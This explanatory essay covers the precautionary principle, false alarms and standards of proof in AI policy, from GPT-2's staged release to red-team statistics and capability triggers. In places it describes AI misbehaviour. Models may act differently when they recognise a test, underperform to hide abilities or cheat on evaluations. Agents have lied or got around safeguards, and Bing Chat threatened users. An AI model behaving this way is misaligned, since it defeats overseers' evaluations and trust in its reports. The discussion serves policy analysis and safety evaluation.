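Opponents of early action often say that past alarms turned out to be false. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked such claims in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter of a European Environment Agency report on late responses to danger. Of the 88 cases they examined in which someone had alleged that regulators acted against a danger that wasn't real, they found that four were false alarms.

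The four cases concerned swine flu in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. In most of the other cases, the danger was real or scientists had not settled the question. Some were not examples of needless regulation, because regulators had never acted on the alarm or had replaced one risk with another.

The swine flu case shows that acting on a false alarm can do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. It stopped the programme after some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Some people died, and the programme took resources from other health work.

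Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms in 88 cases can't be used to estimate how often regulators act needlessly, because the cases were chosen for being disputed and were not a random sample of precautionary rules. The review also did not count unsettled cases as false alarms. That is reasonable, but some of those dangers may turn out to be unreal, so the number could rise. Lists of mistakes also tend to leave out rules that prevented something useful, because nobody can point to a medicine that a company never developed. The review is good evidence that people often call a regulation needless when it wasn't, but it does little to show that needless regulation is rare.

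Counting false alarms is also a poor way to judge decisions. The government in the worked example is right to act on a 10% danger, since its expected loss is 6 if it acts and 10 if it does nothing. Yet nine times out of ten the danger will turn out not to be real, and critics will call the safeguard a waste. A fair reviewer would ask whether the 10% estimate was reasonable at the time and whether the people who made it were well calibrated.

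### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 is a disputed example of a false alarm in AI. OpenAI announced the language model, which wrote unusually fluent text, in February 2019 but released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Many researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

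GPT-2 was weak compared with later models, and OpenAI probably overestimated what people could do with it. But the lack of observed misuse doesn't prove that the caution was pointless. The delay gave researchers nine months to study the smaller versions and develop ways of detecting the model's text. It may also have prevented some misuse, though this is hard to establish because we can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February.

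OpenAI was largely right about the kind of harm to expect, but the harm came with later systems. Bengio and colleagues report that people use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail, though they say systematic data on how often this happens remain limited. GPT-2 is still a fair example of a warning that came too soon, because a forecast that named a particular model and year would have been wrong.

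OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was a safeguard with few drawbacks. It was easy to reverse, since OpenAI could publish the full model at any time, and it eventually did. The main drawback was that outside researchers had to wait to study the model. The protection was also limited, because two computer science graduates announced in August 2019 that they had reproduced the full model with about $50,000 of computing. A company that withholds a model today can also expect the protection to last only until rivals catch up.

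### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Bostrom worries that later warnings will carry less weight if a call for a pause is ignored and no catastrophe follows. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause may have had this effect. Developers ignored it and no catastrophe occurred in those six months, although the institute had not predicted one within that time. Nobody seems to have measured whether the call made people less willing to believe later warnings about AI.

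Better evidence comes from tornado warnings, which are frequent enough for statistical study. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false alarms. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher (a fairly large difference between areas), a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people than would otherwise be expected. This suggests that people who hear many false warnings become less likely to take shelter.

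JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). They surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the actual false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they said they took protective action. People generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. This evidence is less direct than Simmons and Sutter's because it relies on what people said they did rather than on counts of deaths.

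Neither result transfers easily to AI. A tornado warning covers a small area for less than an hour, and everyone soon knows whether the tornado came. Warnings about AI may cover decades, and people often disagree afterwards about whether they came true. AI warnings also come from many people with different views, so an audience may lose trust in one of those people or in the whole subject.

A government can still include lost trust in its calculation. If each false alarm in the worked example adds a loss of T because people pay less attention to the next warning, the expected loss from acting now is 6 + 0.9T. Acting now is still better than never acting if T is below about 4.4. T would be small for preparations that nobody notices but could be large for an emergency shutdown.

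Careful wording can reduce the trust lost when a warning doesn't come true. If a minister announces that an AI system will cause a disaster and none happens, the public has good reason to trust her less. She could instead say that there is a 10% chance of disaster, that this is high enough to justify the safeguard, and that she expects the safeguard to prove unnecessary. A year without a disaster would then match what she had told people to expect.

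## Setting the standard of proof and obtaining the evidence

A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to justify a given action. A minister who adopts a safeguard because there is a 10% chance of disaster is applying one. The same 10% might not justify banning an industry, but it would be more than enough to justify asking companies to report accidents. People who call for "enough" evidence about AI often don't say which action they have in mind.

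### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

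Accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one rarely do equal harm. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a partial history of cold fusion research, quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on how institutions handle this difference. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. Criminal courts instead let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

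A government can turn this into a number. Let C be what society loses if the government acts and the danger isn't real, and B what society gains if the government acts and the danger is real. Acting is better than doing nothing if the probability of the danger is above

C / (C + B)

In the earlier worked example, the harm would cost $100 million, and the safeguard was worth adopting if the chance of harm was above 5%. The table adds a cheaper measure and a more drastic one, with invented figures in millions of dollars.

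| Measure | Cost, real danger or not | Loss prevented if the danger is real | Beats doing nothing above | Beats the measure in the row above, above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, which allows a faster response | 0.2 | 20 | 1% | – |
| A safeguard | 4 | 80 | 5% | 6.3% |
| A ban | 15 | 100 | 15% | 55% |

The ban is better than doing nothing if the danger is more than 15% likely. But if the safeguard is available, the ban is the better choice only if the danger is more than 55% likely. People are therefore right to demand strong evidence for the ban, but that demand is no reason to oppose the reporting rule.

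The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let somebody else decide what to do. That is good advice, but Douglas showed in 2000 that scientists have to accept or reject some claims before they have a probability to report. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, for example, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does.

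Similar choices arise in AI research. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest in which machine learning models scored poorly at predicting people's life outcomes. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss a chance to help people more effectively. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste money on systems that harm the people they are supposed to help. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the view that science should be free of values has become less popular among philosophers since 2000. Researchers who face such a choice should at least say which error they tried harder to avoid.

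### How much a clean safety test proves

AI companies often support a claim of safety with a red-team evaluation, in which testers try to make a model produce something harmful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a test with no harmful answers should change a reader's mind. She compares a dangerous model, which gives harmful answers to a share p of prompts, with an acceptable one that does so half as often. If a model answers n prompts without harm, the odds that it is the dangerous kind change by a factor of

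[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Suppose a regulator starts with a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and the model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, a public test with 520 prompts. If dangerous models misbehave on 1% of prompts, the chance falls to about 2%. If they misbehave on one prompt in 1,000, it falls only to 16%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 310 prompts at the 1% rate, 3,100 at one in 1,000, and 31,000 at one in 10,000.

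A test that finds no failures can therefore be good evidence that common failures are absent, but it is nearly worthless for ruling out rare ones. Kaur doesn't claim to know how rare the worst failures are, but she argues that if they are rare enough, regulators should stop asking for larger tests of this kind and require other evidence.

One option is a test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose a team of skilled testers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails once, the odds of danger fall ninefold. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, the same reduction would otherwise take about 4,400 prompts. If the team would succeed against 90% of both kinds, its failure doesn't change the odds. Companies that publish only the success rate of attacks therefore leave out how well the test distinguishes the two kinds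 of model, which readers also need to know.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. If it does, a thousand harmless answers may all result from its recognising the test, and so not be independent evidence. As with the doubtful liver slides, the result also depends on how borderline cases are scored. Kaur notes that the failure rate rises under a stricter judge, because more borderline answers are counted as harmful.

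### Weak and strong precaution

Precautionary principles are general rules for acting before the evidence is complete. The weak form says that uncertainty is not a good reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Governments endorsed a version of it for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration. The strong form prohibits any activity that could cause serious harm until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

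Few people reject the weak form of the precautionary principle, because it only rules out one excuse for inaction. A government can accept it and still argue that a particular measure isn't cost-effective. The strong form is clearer about what to do, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that, applied consistently, it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because precautions have dangers too. Countries that give up nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator that approves medicines slowly may protect some patients while others die waiting. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks.

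His objection applies to AI. Developing more powerful systems might lead to a loss of human control, while stopping might delay cures or let a less careful developer take the lead, so the strong principle forbids both. Hansson designed his test of alternative effects to detect this problem.

Defenders of strong precaution can limit where it applies. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed planning for the worst case only if decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about the benefits they would give up, and face an outcome they cannot accept. These conditions might justify keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, because the possible benefit seems small. They give less support to halting all advanced AI, because many people care a lot about the possible benefits. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophes, if governments also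 count the costs and dangers of those precautions.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In their 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. That request is reasonable given the arithmetic above. But Casper and colleagues replied that existing evidence gives a biased picture of the dangers, and that waiting for more evidence can prevent researchers from obtaining it.

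They describe several sources of bias:

- **Companies choose what to disclose.** In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had caused it.
- **Some harms are easier to measure.** Developers can readily train a model to stop making openly hostile remarks about a group of people, but it may still associate the group with worse things in ways that are harder to detect.
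- **New kinds of failure leave no record in advance.** The space shuttle *Challenger* had completed nine launches before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a 1-in-50 chance of failing on each flight would complete nine flights 83% of the time, so the record was weak evidence of safety.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies. They print three unattributed statements and invite readers to guess which are about AI. Only one is about AI, and it comes from a 2024 letter by members of Congress. A doctor made another to Congress in 1965, about tobacco, and the physicist Fred Singer wrote the third in 1990, about climate change.

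The comparison with tobacco shows that people can use reasonable-sounding requests for evidence to delay action, but not that the evidence about AI is equally strong. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and there is no comparable finding that AI will cause a catastrophe. A closer parallel is that companies control much of the evidence in both cases.

The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

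They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine. The United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute that studies AI.

Many of the measures require companies to keep written records. This is useful because lawyers commonly advise companies not to record dangers in emails and memos, which an opponent could use in court. Without a duty to keep records, companies will never create some of the evidence that governments are waiting for.

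But process rules can also be burdensome. Casper and colleagues call the cost of accidentally registering too many companies practically negligible, which seems right for a short form but not for a long outside assessment of every new model. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hinder open-source developers and discourage research. A process rule also becomes substantive if a regulator can block a model by rejecting its assessment. The standard of proof should depend on how much of a burden a rule imposes, whether the rule is procedural or substantive.

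### How far the two sides still differ

The gap has narrowed. In July 2025 the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article, with three others, recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. These recommendations largely overlap with the list from Casper and colleagues. The group also acknowledged that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had exploited uncertainty, and this time they disclosed several of their own company ties.

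Bommasani and his co-authors want governments to encourage testing before release, while Casper and colleagues would let governments require it. They also disagree about how to decide which models a rule should cover. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus on such thresholds. Some researchers support them if governments design them well, some consider computation a poor measure of risk, and others would use it only alongside more direct measures.

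Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on computation or cost, mainly for process rules. This follows from inductive risk, because the consequences of a mistake depend on the rule. If a threshold wrongly covers a harmless model, its developer fills in an unnecessary form under a registration rule but loses a product under a ban. A rough measure may therefore be good enough for registration but not for a ban.

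Neither side has said how strong the evidence must be before a government restricts what developers may build. The 2025 article leaves to future work the question of which evidence should lead to which actions. It does suggest agreeing in advance on how to respond if a danger appears, which people can do even if they disagree about whether it will.

### Are science's standards too slow?

Ajeya Cotra, the Planned Obsolescence writer who sympathised with Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to using risk probabilities in policy, wants to keep science's high standards. She argues that people begin with different beliefs and have conflicting interests, so they need findings strong enough to convince nearly everyone. Practices such as repeating experiments and registering them in advance help because nobody can check whether a researcher is honest.

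Demanding a high standard of proof causes delay. Svante Arrhenius first estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet. By Cotra's reckoning, scientists took about eighty years to reach a consensus, and the first report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change came 94 years after Arrhenius's estimate. Cotra points out that Arrhenius's argument was speculative too, so people shouldn't dismiss a claim just because it is speculative.

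Cotra's example of research falling behind is METR's 2025 experiment with experienced programmers. The same design no longer worked when researchers tried to study newer tools from late 2025. Some participants dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to do their normal work without AI.

Cotra still thinks researchers could agree in time on enough facts to support serious technical standards. They used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents or connect them to the internet, but now they can study thousands of cases in which agents lied, cheated or got around safeguards. These cases give good reason to expect agreement about how present systems behave, but less reason to expect it about superintelligence, which nobody can test yet.

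Cotra's comparison between science and the courts also suggests a way to act sooner. American police need probable cause to search a house, which is much less evidence than a jury needs to convict. Governments can likewise require less evidence for making a company report incidents than for banning its product. They can keep science's high standard for deciding whether a danger is real and use a lower one for investigating it.

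### Who has to prove what

When evidence is inconclusive, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. AI companies have partly settled this in their own safety policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025. The policies METR originally studied all used capability thresholds, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. If a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to apply stricter safeguards.

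A company may also apply a stricter risk level as a precaution, before it knows whether the model has reached the threshold. There are three prominent examples:

- In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" protections, which include stronger security and filters against requests for help with weapons. The company hadn't established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out as it had for earlier models.
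- In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.
- In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the level.

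In each case, the company treated an inconclusive result as a reason for more protection, so the burden of proof was on showing that the model was safe. In the third case, the precaution proved correct within a month. But the companies wrote the thresholds, ran many of the tests and interpreted the results, and they can change the rules.

Anthropic did so in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate, but Semafor reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is defensible, since a pause protects the public less if a less careful developer continues. But the exception lets the company continue when competition is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

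A law could set a burden of proof that companies can't change. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers of the most capable models test them for catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced those risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that the government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

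Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. Anthropic's framework clearly makes developers produce the evidence, but a power to block models that "pose a significant risk" could leave the government with the duty to persuade. A model might then go on sale if its tests were inconclusive. A checkpoint system that Dario Amodei has suggested would put both duties on developers. As NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes it, once a model reached a set capability threshold, the company would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it.

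*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible law that includes risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on the speed of development. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next generation, except for safety work. A government agency could extend the wait and would set the capability thresholds, for which Amodei gives no values.

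Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models might separate the start of full self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days add up to between 12 and 18 months. Either total could be too short, and a wait of any length produces evidence only if somebody tests the model during that time and a bad result can extend the wait.

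### From evidence to action

Without an agreed standard of proof, governments improvise. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. They may have had good reasons each time, but outsiders can't tell what evidence led to the restrictions or what changed.

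A government can avoid this by making four decisions in advance:

1. **Choose measures that would reveal whether the danger is real.** The measure should fit the question. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, recommend studies of how much AI helps would-be attackers for biological weapons, and gradual release with real-world trials for effects on mental health. For harms that are already occurring, Knowledge at Wharton's *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (2026) proposes a standard tracking system that independent parties verify.
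2. **Set triggers.** A trigger is an observable result, fixed in advance, that sets off a stated action or review. It needs the same precision as a forecast. For example, people could count the automation of half of AI research, one of the triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest, by tasks, hours or cost. OpenAI's figures for the tasks its agents complete wouldn't settle the matter, because they are not shares of all research.
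3. **Name who measures and what follows.** The people who measure need legal access to the models, and their jobs shouldn't depend on the result. The response should be in proportion to the evidence, so a single alarming test might lead to a review or a short delay instead of a ban.
4. **Fix a review date.** On that date, officials either renew the measure with reasons or let it lapse. They should also check whether it produced any useful evidence.

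### A trigger for software projects that take weeks

Sarma and colleagues' other trigger is an AI system that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. Detecting this would require a new test, because METR's standard tasks are too short.

Suppose a government institute commissions 20 unpublished projects that would each take a skilled programmer three weeks. A model completes a project if it works without human help and independent engineers accept the result. The institute tests each leading model before its developer starts using it internally. If a model completes 10 of the 20, the government reviews its security rules within 30 days, and the developer must restrict access to the model in the meantime. The arrangement ends after a year unless the government renews it.

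The trigger can fail by chance. A model that can complete half of all such projects has a 41% chance of completing fewer than 10 of these 20, in which case the institute would miss it. Lowering the threshold to 7 would reduce the chance of missing that model to 6%, but it would also create a 39% chance of raising the alarm over a model that can complete only 30% of such projects. Because a false alarm leads only to a review and a short restriction, 7 is probably the better threshold. If the trigger led to a ban, a higher threshold and more projects would make sense.

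The model can also distort the result by underperforming when it recognises the test, which would hide a real ability, or by cheating, which would exaggerate one. Engineers would have to examine how it worked as well as what it produced, and they might still miss the distortion. Developers could also train models on similar projects until the score no longer reflected how well the models did other work.

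A correct warning can still come too late. Casper and Mindermann report estimates that open-weight models are three to twelve months behind the leading closed ones. If the government takes a year to change its rules after a closed model meets the trigger, people may by then be able to download an open-weight model with the same abilities. Officials therefore need to draft the response before the trigger is met. The project test could also miss the danger, because a model might become good at breaking into computers before it can finish a three-week project.

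Finally, the government might do nothing. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI systems have passed professional examinations, and tests that were expected to stay difficult for years have become too easy for them, but no single milestone has dramatically changed policy. People argue about what each result means, and nobody can foresee all the circumstances in which it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues would therefore use the indicators to guide continuing assessment instead.

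That caution makes sense for drastic measures, but if a trigger has no automatic consequence, officials can ignore it. A compromise is to make a mild response automatic and let a named official cancel it by publishing reasons. In the example, the developer would have to restrict access for 30 days unless the head of the agency explained publicly why the result didn't justify it. The official could still respond to unforeseen circumstances but would have to defend a decision to do nothing.
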